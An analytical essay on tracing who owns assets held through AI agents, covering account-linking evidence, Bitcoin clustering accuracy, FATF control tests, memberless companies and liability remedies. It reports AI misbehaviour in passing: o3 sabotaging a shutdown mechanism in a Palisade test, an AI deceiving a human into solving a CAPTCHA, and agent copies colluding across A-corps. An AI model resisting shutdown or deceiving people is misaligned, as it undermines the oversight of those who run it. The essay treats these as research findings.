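The number of accounts on a platform is a poor guide to how many people control them. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that these agents had only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A simple program could register millions more. Wiz's Gal Nagli pointed out in Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one, so outsiders would have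 struggled to work out the number of owners from the posts.

### What investigators compare

When no record names the owner, investigators look for things that the accounts share.

| Shared feature | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | The bank, or anyone if the money moves on a public blockchain | A wallet firm tops up all its customers' agents from one treasury |
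| Card or billing details | The account provider and the card issuer | An employer pays for its staff |
| Device or network address | The service that the account logs in to | The users share an office or a cloud provider |
| Timing | The service, or anyone on a public blockchain | Many programs run on the hour |
| Where the money ends up | The banks involved, or anyone on a public blockchain | Many customers buy from one popular seller |

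No single feature is strong evidence of common control, but a combination can be. In their study of x402 payments, Ling and colleagues describe a wallet that put $10,000 into a group and gave 337 other wallets exactly $50 or $40 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient and none to an outside seller. The recipient took in about $416,000 and sent 98 per cent of it back to the wallet that had funded the group. Funding many wallets from one source is normal, but a seller has no ordinary reason to return its takings to whoever funded its customers.

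Timing can connect accounts that have different sources of money. Three wallets that almost always paid themselves received their first funds from two exchanges, Binance and Gate, but all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Police could ask the exchanges whose accounts the money came from.

It took 112 wallets to account for more than half of the payments on the Base blockchain, but only three operators once the wallets were grouped in this way. Ling and colleagues do not claim, however, that every group has a single controller.

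### How a provider linked thousands of accounts

Companies that provide accounts can see payment details and network addresses that never appear on a blockchain. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to reach its Claude models. Anthropic did not sell access to them in China. The report says the companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

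The evidence differed between the companies. Accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic compared their timing with the company's published product plans and noticed that nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

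Payment methods and timing can show that accounts are under common control without showing who controls them. Anthropic identified the companies partly from traces that a more careful user might not have left.

It also had to deal with intermediaries, because the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. A test that traced all these accounts to the reseller would have been correct, but attributing them all to one AI company would have meant blaming it for other people's requests. Mossack Fonseca's files posed a similar problem because they often led only to an intermediary.

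Anthropic said it was highly confident in its conclusions and that industry partners had seen the same activity in some cases. But Anthropic competes with the three companies, and it described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

### How accurately can investigators link crypto addresses?

Researchers have measured the accuracy of account linking most thoroughly for Bitcoin, where one person can create any number of addresses. The most widely used method is the multi-input heuristic, a rule of thumb that treats all addresses paying into one transaction as belonging to the same person. Suppose Mary has two bitcoins at one address and three at another, and spends all five in a single payment. She needs the keys to both addresses, so the rule links them. If either address later pays jointly with a third, the rule links the third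 to Mary's other addresses too.

The rule fails when several people combine their payments in one transaction to protect their privacy. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, explain that a single transaction can be enough to merge unrelated users. Every address linked to any of those users then ends up in the same group.

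Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested the rule against address lists that European crypto firms had to give the authorities. Among the listed addresses, the rule never linked addresses from different firms, and it linked 71 per cent of the address pairs that belonged to the same firm. One large firm accounted for much of that success, and the rule failed almost completely for some others.

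The results were much worse for whole groups, including addresses that were on nobody's list. Precision, the share of the links that were correct, was 0.36, and recall, the share of the true links that the rule found, was 0.44. Some of the extra addresses may belong to the firms but be missing from the lists, in which case the precision figure is too low. Even so, an investigator who starts with one address and relies on the whole group could easily attribute a stranger's money to that address's owner.

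Commercial tracing firms combine such rules with other information. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared data from Chainalysis, the market leader, with records from three illegal services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the results were false positives. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) gives the share of each service's addresses that Chainalysis had found: 95 per cent for Wall Street Market and 79 per cent for Hansa Market, which both sold illegal goods, and 25 per cent for BestMixer, which hid where money came from. Three services are too few to establish whether coverage is generally lower for those that specialise in concealment.

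These studies tested how well investigators can find the addresses of a business with many customers. One person's scattered wallets may be harder to link because they leave fewer transactions to compare. The main Bitcoin rule also does not directly apply on Base, where an ordinary payment comes from a single address. Investigators tracing agents' self-custodied wallets there have to rely more on funding, timing and destination.

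### Why an accurate test can be wrong half the time

A false positive rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare common control is. Suppose a payment firm has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 share a controller and the other 9,900 have separate owners. A test catches 90 per cent of the controller's accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The number of accounts it flags is

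0.90 × 100 + 0.01 × 9,900 = 90 + 99 = 189.

Only 90 of the 189 flagged accounts, or 48 per cent, belong to the controller. If the controller had 10 accounts instead of 100, the test would flag 9 of them along with about 100 others, and only 8 per cent of the flags would be right.

Comparing accounts in pairs makes this harder still. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and both accounts belong to the controller in only 4,950 of them. With the same error rates, the test would flag about 4,455 correct pairs and 500,000 wrong ones, so fewer than one flagged pair in a hundred would be correct.

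Real tests can have similar error rates. Some try to identify the change from a Bitcoin payment, which usually goes back to the payer at a new address. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) measured these tests one at a time. A test based on round amounts identified 47 per cent of the change, with a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent. Another, based on the number of recipients, identified 28 per cent, with a false positive rate of 13 per cent.

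The firm can do much better by running a second test on the 189 flagged accounts. If the second test has the same error rates, it keeps 81 of the controller's 90 accounts, losing 9 more, and about one of the 99 others. Nearly 99 per cent of the remaining flags are then correct. But this improvement depends on the two tests' errors being unrelated. If whatever caused the first test's false flags also affects the second, both tests will flag most of the 99 innocent accounts.

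### When strangers' agents behave alike

Similar behaviour is the evidence most likely to cause that kind of repeated mistake. When one person runs many fake accounts by hand, shared phrasing, working hours and habits can reveal the link. With AI agents, such traits may come from the model or the software around it. Two strangers who give similar instructions to the same model may get agents that write alike, choose the same suppliers and pay at the same intervals. If a test of writing style wrongly links 99 customers of one popular shopping agent, a test of payment timing may well link them too.

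Ling and colleagues explain why the usual signs of fake trading work poorly for agents' payments. Investigators developed these signs for markets where a program stood out from human traders, but an honest agent is also a program and makes frequent, automatic payments. If a data service charges $0.001 per request, all its customers make identical tiny payments. Perfectly regular timing is still some evidence of fake trading, because an agent that responds to real needs usually pays at irregular intervals. However, an honest agent may also pay at regular intervals if its owner has scheduled a task.

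The test they trust most is whether money leaves the group, since this does not depend on how the agents behave. It would not expose every hidden owner. If Mary's 300 agents buy real goods from real shops, money leaves the group even though she controls them all. She could also run different models in different accounts, so dissimilar behaviour does not prove that accounts have separate owners.

A model trained to recognise suspicious behaviour can still mistake an agent's ordinary habits for signs of fakery. Ling and colleagues trained models on examples labelled by people, then applied them to 457,400 payers they could not place in any group. The models classed 88 per cent as behaving like fake traffic. They treat this figure only as an estimate, because both the models and the people who labelled the examples may have made that mistake.

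A wrong link can cause someone to lose their money or freedom. Müller and colleagues want prosecutors and judges to consider the rule's uneven reliability before using its results to justify suspicion, seize assets or support a conviction. Marrinan notes that in *US v. Sterlingov*, a case about the Bitcoin Fog mixing service, the court allowed blockchain analysis as evidence of money laundering. The ruling did not settle how accurate the method would be in another case, particularly one involving agents that share a model.

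### How AI helps investigators

AI can check the links that simpler rules make between accounts. Schnoering and colleagues trained a neural network to place Bitcoin addresses on a kind of map, where addresses that the usual rules group together sit close to one another. If a group contains two clumps that are far apart, the program flags the link between them as a possible mistake and proposes a split. They ran their experiments on a laptop, so a small police unit could afford the method. Because the network learns from the same rules it checks, a person still has to examine the flagged links.

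AI agents can also carry out more of an investigation themselves. *LOCARD* (2026) presents a system of agents for tracing funds across blockchains. Its test data include money that thieves stole from the crypto exchange Bybit and spread across many addresses. The researchers traced groups of these addresses back to common ancestors up to three steps away, though they say the full network probably extends further. *AMLBench* (2026), a set of tests based on real laundering incidents, argues that such systems should be tested on whole investigations, because earlier tests covered only parts of the work, such as labelling an address.

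Providers can use similar tools on records only they have. Anthropic has built software to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. This sharing matters because an owner can spread accounts across several firms, and each firm then sees only a few.

Faster analysis matters because criminals have the same technology. In its July 2026 survey report, FATF warns that they can use AI to plan routes for stolen money and then quickly split it across several services. It recommends that authorities develop "AI-native investigative capabilities". These should save investigators a great deal of time, but they can only analyze evidence that someone has kept.

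### FATF's test of control

Once investigators have grouped a set of wallets, they must still decide whether the person behind them has control in law. The most detailed official guidance on inferring control from conduct is FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (July 2026), which explains how to tell whether anyone has "control or sufficient influence" over a DeFi service. The guidance is meant to identify who must follow anti-money-laundering rules, not who owns the customers' money, but many of the clues would also help identify who controls a business run by agents.

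FATF's definition counts people who can make or materially influence the main decisions "and/or" derive significant economic benefit, so benefit alone may be enough. This goes further than its rules for companies, where benefit is only a clue. To avoid including every small investor, FATF excludes widely shared returns to people who have no influence.

Some indicators of control are visible on the blockchain. Someone may hold the keys that can change or shut down the program, set its fees and risk limits, choose its source of price data, or decide who may use it. Fees may flow to particular addresses, and a few wallets may have most of the votes. Indicators outside the blockchain include running the website, employing the main developers, deciding what they build next, signing for the service's funds, and controlling its public statements. FATF does not set a minimum number of indicators,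 so a supervisor has to judge each service as a whole.

An organisation can look decentralised while its founders still influence it. A company called bZeroX handed its software to Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) in which token holders vote on changes. The founders advertised the move as a way to avoid regulation, but they kept tokens and continued to influence decisions. In 2023 an American court held that the DAO was a "person" under the law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. The judgment carries little weight as a precedent because nobody appeared to defend the DAO.

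FATF sorts DeFi services into three classes:

| Class | Who has control? | What authorities should do |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | People whom the authorities can identify | License or register the service and supervise it |
| Centralised, with controllers who are hard to identify | Somebody, but the authorities cannot readily find out who | Keep looking, and meanwhile limit the risk through the banks, exchanges and others that deal with it |
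| Truly decentralised | Nobody | Limit the risk in the same way, since FATF's standards do not apply to the service itself |

An owner can make a centralised service look decentralised by spreading voting tokens over many wallets, as John spread his shares over five nominees. FATF tells supervisors to look for groups of wallets and patterns of behaviour that suggest one holder. The reliability of their conclusions will depend on the methods used to link addresses. FATF also warns that DeFi is moving to newer blockchains that many tracing tools do not yet cover.

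Few authorities have applied the test. In FATF's 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi service in their territory that fell under FATF's standards. Only one jurisdiction had taken enforcement action against such a service. Some of the 132 may have none to find, because 12 services hold more than 60 per cent of the assets deposited in DeFi. But only 26 jurisdictions had assessed the risks of DeFi, so at least 106 of the 132 had not.

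## Who is the beneficial owner if no human controls the assets?

FATF's guidance on DeFi accepts that some services may have no one in control, and leaves them outside its standards. A company or wallet run solely by an AI agent could fall into a similar gap. Under beneficial ownership rules, a beneficial owner must be a natural person. Control is one test for finding that person, but an autonomous agent may leave no human in control. If so, the search will produce either no name or a purely formal answer, such as a manager who makes no decisions.

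### How strong is the argument?

The rules require the beneficial owner to be a human being. In *Algorithmic Entities*, a study of companies controlled by software, LoPucki (2018) notes that FATF's definition "does not contemplate" them. LoPucki quotes the reasoning behind the definition from *The Puppet Masters*, which is that a company can never be the ultimate controller because a natural person always controls any company that owns another. The definition therefore rests on a factual claim that was safe to make while only people could run companies.

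A person who owns enough of a company is its beneficial owner even without controlling it. If Mary holds all the shares and lets an agent make every decision, she is still the beneficial owner. A trust's settlor also counts, with or without control. The question is therefore difficult only when no human holds a large enough share, or when the assets are in a self-custodied wallet outside any company.

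The condition that no human is in control is also harder to meet than it looks. LoPucki treats software as controlling a company only if it makes the decisions without human participation and its creator can no longer modify it. The software fails that test if Mary keeps the password, even if she never uses it. The European definition similarly covers power that a person has but does not exercise.

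In a May 2025 article for Tax Justice Network, Knobel distinguishes AI agents from programs that follow fixed rules. If Mary's program buys gold below one price and sells it above another, she still controls the company, like a settlor who instructs a trustee. Knobel sees a real problem only when software makes decisions that its developers cannot predict, explain or control. Unpredictability alone seems too weak a test, though, because an employer often cannot predict a manager's decisions but can still dismiss the manager.

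The argument therefore describes an unusual situation, in which nobody owns much of the company and nobody can intervene. LoPucki suggests that people could deliberately launch such companies to avoid liability, by giving the software a general goal such as making money and then surrendering control. If the software later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it, and might have to settle for a lesser charge of launching the software recklessly.

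### Knobel's four cases

Knobel distinguishes four ways in which AI might be involved in a company. The table sets each beside an older problem.

| Who sets up the company | Who controls it | Closest older problem |
|---|---|---|
| A person, using AI to fake an identity | That person | A nominee, except that this one does not exist |
| AI, on a person's behalf | That person | Shelf companies produced in bulk |
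| A person | AI | An owner who takes no part in the business |
| AI | AI | Circular ownership |

If AI only forges a passport or fills in the forms, a human still controls the company, and investigators face a familiar task. But if Mary sets up a company and lets an AI agent run it alone, Knobel thinks she could not reasonably be considered its controller, especially if she has no technical knowledge and only paid for the service. Under the law, she might still be registered as its owner.

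The hardest case is when Mary asks an agent to make money and the agent decides by itself to form companies. She may own none of them. Knobel compares this with circular ownership, where investigators can still identify whoever signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts. If an agent does that work, investigators who follow the same evidence will find software instead of a person.

Registries could try to keep agents out with the tests websites use to tell humans from programs. Knobel expects AI to pass them eventually. He mentions in ACAMS Today that an AI has already got round one by hiring a person to solve the puzzle and claiming to be blind.

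### Would it help to name whoever benefits?

Knobel proposes counting anyone who benefits from an AI-controlled company as a beneficial owner, as Colombia does for companies in general. People will mostly launch these companies for money, and the money has to leave the company to reach them, so a registry would need to record the company's assets, bank accounts and payments as well as its owner's passport details. Knobel would also make the people who benefit liable for harm, so that victims have at least one human to sue.

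This remedy misses an agent that reinvests all its income. Suppose an agent sells online storage and spends everything it earns on more storage. Its company grows richer, but only the suppliers receive money. A register that named them would list the shareholders of a cloud company, who don't know what the agent is doing.

Some founders might want this arrangement. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical wealthy person who endows software to archive the internet for ever because they do not trust people to continue the work. In LoPucki's less generous examples, the software might promote the founder's products, harass the founder's opponents or manipulate share prices. Each of these uses would benefit someone without the benefit appearing in any payment record.

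The agent might also have instructions to reinvest for ten years and then pay Mary. Tax Justice Network's proposed wording includes anyone who "may obtain" a benefit, so it would cover her from the start, but investigators would still have to find the instructions.

Knobel's later article proposes a remedy that does not depend on payments. Every company would need at least one human who accepts liability for it, and someone would verify that person when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Without the second check, an agent could avoid the first by buying a shelf company. Until registries can reliably detect AI-generated video, Knobel would suspend remote company formation and require the person to appear at a police station or bank. Countries could also require a local resident, or confirmation by a licensed professional who would be risking their career.

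EU law requires member states to allow online formation of at least private limited companies, so they could not adopt the whole proposal unless that law changed. Mary could also send her clerk, but a clerk who might have to pay the company's debts has much more reason to refuse than one who risks only a fine. The larger gap is that people can open a self-custodied wallet without forming a legal entity, so there is no registration step at which to ask for the human.

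### Can a company exist with no human member?

Knobel suspects that "humanless companies" may already exist without anyone noticing. American lawyers have debated for more than a decade whether they would be lawful. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern pointed out that Bitcoin lets software do business without its finances being tied to any person, and suggested a limited liability company (LLC) as the software's legal form. An LLC's owners, known as members, can write most of its rules in a private operating agreement.

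Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. Mary forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. She withdraws as a member.

If this works, the LLC can own property, sign contracts and sue, with no human inside it.

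In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) objects that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the statute's working rules, which provide for periods without members. A model law that several states follow allows 90 days without members by default and lets the operating agreement change that period. Virginia sets no default limit. Even an LLC that must dissolve continues to exist while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years.

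Bayern seems right that these statutes tolerate an LLC without members for a time, but it is less clear that they allow one indefinitely. Bayern accepts that legislators who allowed LLCs to start without members were thinking of shelf companies waiting for a buyer. LoPucki finds Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable.

Using two companies avoids the dispute over LLCs with no members. Mary forms LLCs A and B, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC now has one member, so neither breaks a rule that requires members. LoPucki doubts the version with no members but accepts that this "dyad" would work. This is circular ownership again, except that software replaces the person who signs for the bank account.

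Another of Bayern's methods keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to join, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven refusals can therefore block a change, and the founder pays 20 members in advance to vote no. If the members have equal shares, each holds 0.1 per cent, so a bank using a 25 per cent threshold would find no owner. It would also find no controller, since no member can impose a decision.

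Scherer's broader objection is that courts would reject software-run companies as absurd, because law exists to order human affairs. Bayern answers with an example in which an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. This is a good answer to the neighbours, but it is less persuasive against a government, which does not need to show a loss. Bayern agrees that states can regulate or dissolve these companies and that legislators could change the statutes.

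Other countries are stricter. In Germany, according to Bayern and colleagues, a limited company can lose its only member, for example by inheriting its own shares, but the prevailing view is that it may then continue only for a transitional period before it dissolves. Britain requires a human director, which would at least put one person's name on the record.

But one permissive American state may be enough to let companies that no human controls operate elsewhere, since other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place where it was formed. LoPucki fears that states competing for company fees would never agree to ban such companies. Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic, because a large country could refuse unregistered companies access to its market or to computing power.

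A ban would be hard to enforce even in a state that wanted one. LoPucki filed a 2016 annual tax report for a Delaware corporation that had no directors. The law requires the report to name a director, but the online form could be submitted without one. Delaware accepted the payment, and in August 2017 its website still showed the corporation in good standing. Bayern adds that operating agreements are private and that a founder could name a false member. The register would then look normal, and investigators would have no reason to ask whether software ran the company.

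### Which human should answer for the assets?

If the usual tests find nobody, the law could choose another person with some connection to the agent. There are four obvious candidates.

| Candidate | Where investigators could look | When the choice fails or misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Formation papers and the agent's first instructions | The agent formed the company itself, or the founder has died |
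| Funder | Bank and blockchain records of the first payments | The funder was an ordinary lender, or the money came from customers |
| Beneficiary | Payments out of the company | The agent pays nobody, or pays someone who never asked for the money |
| Whoever can switch the agent off | Computing accounts, passwords and keys | Copies run elsewhere, or the switch belongs to a cloud provider |

The person who can switch the agent off comes closest to having control as the law already defines it. The power to stop an agent should count, though, only if the same person can also change its instructions or take its assets. A cloud provider can switch off any customer's agent, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze its money, without directing the business. LoPucki's test of whether anyone can still modify the software fits this standard better than a test based on the off switch alone.

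The off switch must also work. In a 2025 experiment that Arbel and colleagues describe, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The test was staged and newer models have since surpassed o3, but the result still gives investigators a reason to check that a person who supposedly controls an agent can stop it in practice.

Beneficiaries come next, since they have an obvious motive and payments to them leave records. Funders are a weaker choice, because someone who gave an agent $100 may have no connection to the million dollars it has since earned. The first payment can still be a useful lead.

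The founder is the best fallback. The rules for trusts already treat the settlor as a beneficial owner, even though the settlor may also have no say once the trust exists. The founder also chose to give up control. If founders had to answer for companies that nobody controls, they would have a reason to keep the ability to intervene.

This rule would be harsh on someone who merely asked an agent to design a shoe. Arbel and colleagues argue that holding a human liable deters nothing if that person could not practicably have prevented the harm. This is a good reason to limit the founder's liability, but the register should still name the founder. It should also state why, as with senior managers under the new European rules, so that nobody mistakes a founder without control for an owner.

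When all four searches fail, as they sometimes will, a court can still deal with the property. American courts have long heard cases against things whose owners are unknown, including one in the 1820s against 422 casks of wine. Such a case lets the court decide who should have the casks, without making the casks responsible for anything. A court could do the same for a house or a bank balance that an agent had been managing.

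### Could the AI itself be the controller?

If no human controls the assets, the agent does in the everyday sense, but the law cannot hold it responsible. Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot* that nobody can sue a robot because the law treats it as property. Knobel adds that there is no jail for AI, so penalties that deter human criminals may have no effect on an agent.

Arbel and colleagues disagree about penalties. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so if breaking the law means losing them, a competent agent will take that into account, whether or not it feels anything. They think penalizing the agent matters most when the human has taken reasonable care but cannot watch every decision. When an employee commits a crime that the employer could not have foreseen, the law punishes the employee, and they want a similar option for agents.

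To penalise an agent, a court must first know which agent acted. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean the link from an AI's actions to a human. "Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with coherent goals.

They explain the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If instead both twins are happy as long as either one succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and only a penalty on both is effective. A court has to know how the twins' goals are related before deciding whom to punish.

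A court would not know how many AI agents it was dealing with. Seventeen copies of one agent, each with its own task, might count as one agent or seventeen. A team of agents can mix models from several companies. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Outsiders also cannot reliably read an agent's goals from its software, so they have to infer them from its behaviour.

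In Palisade's experiment, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. This evidence is thin because a change of wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

One proposal is to use shared property to settle the question. An A-corp would own the money and computing power, and its AI manager would decide which other AIs could use them. Suppose the manager has to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of the same model has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy compare taxi prices but would not let it spend the travel budget. It could allow the copy to do more as it became more confident that they wanted the same thing.

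Managers will sometimes mistakenly give full access to an AI with different goals. When that happens, the two will race to spend the budget and the A-corp will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to be those whose members share the same goals. A court would not have to count copies, because it would treat everything that acts with the A-corp's key as one agent and take the penalty from the A-corp's property.

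Arbel and colleagues reject the charge that they treat software as human, saying they assume only that it pursues goals, not that it has feelings. They also address the worry that an agent might behave well until it had enough money to do serious harm. They argue that courts could confiscate an A-corp's assets and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping it. This is reassuring about gradual wrongdoing, but confiscation would come too late if the harm were sudden and very large. They answer the fear that A-corps would accumulate wealth at humans' expense by arguing that governments could tax and redistribute it.

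Making the AI responsible could also let humans escape liability. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post about a different proposal, warns that if a more capable AI shields its developer from more liability, developers will have a reason to release highly autonomous systems. The A-corp reduces this risk because it must have human owners. But Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that those owners can withdraw the profits, and an AI that expects to lose the money anyway has less reason to protect it.

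The most serious objection for tracing assets is that one agent could use several A-corps. Arbel and colleagues mention evasion by switching identities but do not answer it in detail. Suppose copies of one agent manage two A-corps, and each copy is satisfied if either succeeds. Like the twins who cover for each other, one A-corp can take the risks and lose its property while the other keeps the gains. The copies look like two agents because their property is separate, but they share one set of goals. Investigators would have to check whether A-corps are under common control, using the same evidence of funding and timing that they use to link accounts.

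## What would it take to trace most assets held through AI agents?

Investigators would need to do less of this detective work if hidden owners lost something by staying hidden. Currently, a company that lists a nominee as its beneficial owner can trade, borrow and pay dividends just as well as one that lists its real owner.

### Why people tell a land registry the truth

A house buyer, by contrast, wants the land registry to record the right name, because registration protects the title. *Ownership Beneath* (Douglas and Layard, 2024) adds that the state's guarantee of that title also speeds up sales and gives the market confidence.

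Knobel gives the same explanation for why some parts of company registries are reliable. Registrars long accepted mostly whatever companies told them about their directors, and this worked well because a company needs outsiders to know who can sign for it.

A land registry reliably identifies only the legal owner. Someone who holds a flat through a company gets the state's protection and stays anonymous, which Knobel calls the best of both worlds. Rewarding registration reveals only who collects the reward, and that can be a trusted nominee who passes it on. Any remedy for AI agents has to deal with nominees of this kind.

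### No legal effect without registration

One remedy is to apply a stricter version of the land registry's rule to companies. Under Tax Justice Network's *Roadmap to Effective Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (2023), a company could not exist until it had registered all its legal and beneficial owners. If it later stopped updating its entry, the registry would suspend and eventually remove it, banks could not move its money, and its contracts would be void. A director who resigned would stay liable until the register showed the change. The reasoning is that criminals can treat a fine as a business expense but can do little with a company that does not legally exist.

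The proposal would also make using a nominee risky, because the law would treat the registered person as the sole owner, whatever a private agreement said. If Mary registered her clerk as the owner, the clerk could keep the company and Mary could not get it back in court. That should deter people from using strangers as nominees. It would matter less to someone who uses a spouse or a child, as many of the owners in the FATF and Egmont Group cases did. AI agents might weaken this deterrent further, since Mary could keep the passwords herself and have an agent empty the company's accounts as soon as the clerk stopped cooperating.

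Switzerland introduced a milder version in July 2015, according to Mondaq. Anyone whose stake in an unlisted company reached 25 per cent had a month to tell the company who the beneficial owner was, and could not vote or receive dividends until they did. Britain's rule for foreign companies that own property is also milder, and it applies to sales as well as purchases. An unregistered company cannot pass legal title to a buyer, so the buyer may become the beneficial owner while the seller remains the legal owner.

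The gaps in the British register are partly due to the law. Douglas and Layard point out that a company could get its registration number by stating that it had been unable to identify its owners. A rule that ties a legal benefit to disclosure works only if the benefit depends on a verified name rather than a completed form.

It would also hurt bystanders. If a company's contracts are void, a supplier who has already delivered the goods may not be able to enforce payment. Tax Justice Network would therefore make businesses check the register before they deal with a company, perhaps only for contracts above $10,000 at first. A small firm that missed a deadline could become unable to trade. The loss of privacy is easier to reduce. Tax Justice Network wants the register open to everyone, which European courts would probably not allow, but a supplier needs to know only whether the entry is valid.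 The register could show that and keep the owner's name private.

If the rule applied to AI agents, nobody could legally own what an unregistered agent had bought. This is a serious threat for a flat or a bank balance, because the owner will eventually need a court or a bank to recognise the title. The threat is weak for crypto-assets in a self-custodied wallet, since whoever has the key can spend them without anyone recognising their ownership.

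### Making owners pay part of the debts

Knobel's more radical remedy is pro rata liability, which makes owners answer for a company's unpaid debts in proportion to their stakes. *Rethinking Limited Liability* (Knobel 2021) gives the example of John, who invests in an oil shipping company through a shell company. After a spill, a claim against the shell is useless because it may have only one dollar of capital, so John himself has to be liable. This requires a record of the beneficial owner behind every share, with no 25 per cent threshold for disclosure.

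The main argument for the change is fairness, because shareholders keep all of a company's gains while some of its losses fall on people who never agreed to bear them, such as accident victims. Companies can also exist without limited liability. California held shareholders directly liable until 1931, and in 1926 most American states still made the shareholders of state banks liable for more than they had invested.

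Pro rata liability would give creditors a new reason to look for owners, but it would also give the owners of a company in debt a new reason to stay off the register. A land registry has the opposite effect, because a house buyer gains by being on it. According to an article from Cambridge Judge Business School about extending shareholders' liability, wealthy investors might put their assets in a trust or invest through somebody who has no assets. Knobel describes a case in Jersey in which a man embezzled millions from a company, which could not collect from a trust he had set up, even though he was a beneficiary and controlled the trustee.

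Legal scholars had a similar argument more than thirty years ago, when Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders liable pro rata for harm that companies cause. Joseph Grundfest objected that shares in risky companies would move to investors from whom nobody could collect. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, replied that courts could see through most such schemes, but accepted that shareholders abroad were the hardest case. They suggested that in dangerous industries at least 60 per cent of shareholders, an admittedly arbitrary figure, should be people or institutions that American courts could reach, unless the company bought a great deal of insurance. Mary's clerk would pose Grundfest's problem on a small scale, since nobody can collect a judgment from someone with no money.

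LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, would instead hold liable only the beneficial owner who controlled the company when it did wrong. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands, and anyone who failed to pay could not do business in the United States. The rule would spare small investors and give victims a reason to prove who was in control. But it bases liability on actual control, so an owner who let an AI agent run the company and never intervened could argue that she had only the capacity to control it.

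Any of these rules might discourage useful but risky investment, as Knobel concedes. Arbel and colleagues instead keep limited liability for their A-corps, partly as a reward for registering, though they would reconsider if it left too much harm uncompensated. Their approach is the better starting point for tracing, because owners who don't register would forgo limited liability. Pro rata liability would also do nothing about self-custodied wallets, because a person who holds crypto-assets directly has no company and so no limited liability to give up.

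### Refusing to deal with unregistered agents

The third remedy puts the duty on whoever deals with the agent. Arbel and colleagues doubt that customers' preferences alone would make agents register, since some people harmed by agents, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with them. They would require agents to carry valid credentials whenever they take economically significant actions, and require businesses and platforms to check those credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting false credentials would be an offence.

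Mary may not care about a fine she expects to avoid, but this rule relies on the shop, the bank and the computing company, which have premises or licences that the authorities can find. It is also the only one of these remedies that would have much effect on self-custodied wallets, because her agent could still hold coins without registering but could not easily spend them with a law-abiding seller. The agent could still buy from sellers in countries without the rule, so large economies would have to recognise one another's credentials and press other countries to join.

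The main practical burden is that every online business would need to tell agents from people. Chan and colleagues consider treating any visitor who acts faster than a human as a suspected agent, but an agent can slow down or write an ordinary program to do the buying. They also suggest giving agents separate channels with fewer limits on speed. That should attract honest agents, but an agent whose owner wants to stay hidden would still have strong reason to pose as a person.

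A shop does not need to see the principal's name, but an identifier that works across many services leaves a trail. If that trail leaked, attackers could pick out the agents worth robbing, learn which websites they use, and plant instructions there for the agents to follow. Compulsory registration could also shut out people without good identity documents, at a time when more shopping and paperwork may go through agents. Knobel recalls that informal workers similarly lost access to the financial system when banks began asking customers to prove where their money came from.

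Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version that covers only areas such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving. If it also covered sellers of computing power, it would trace almost as many assets as the full version while exempting most small shops.

### A worked example with invented numbers

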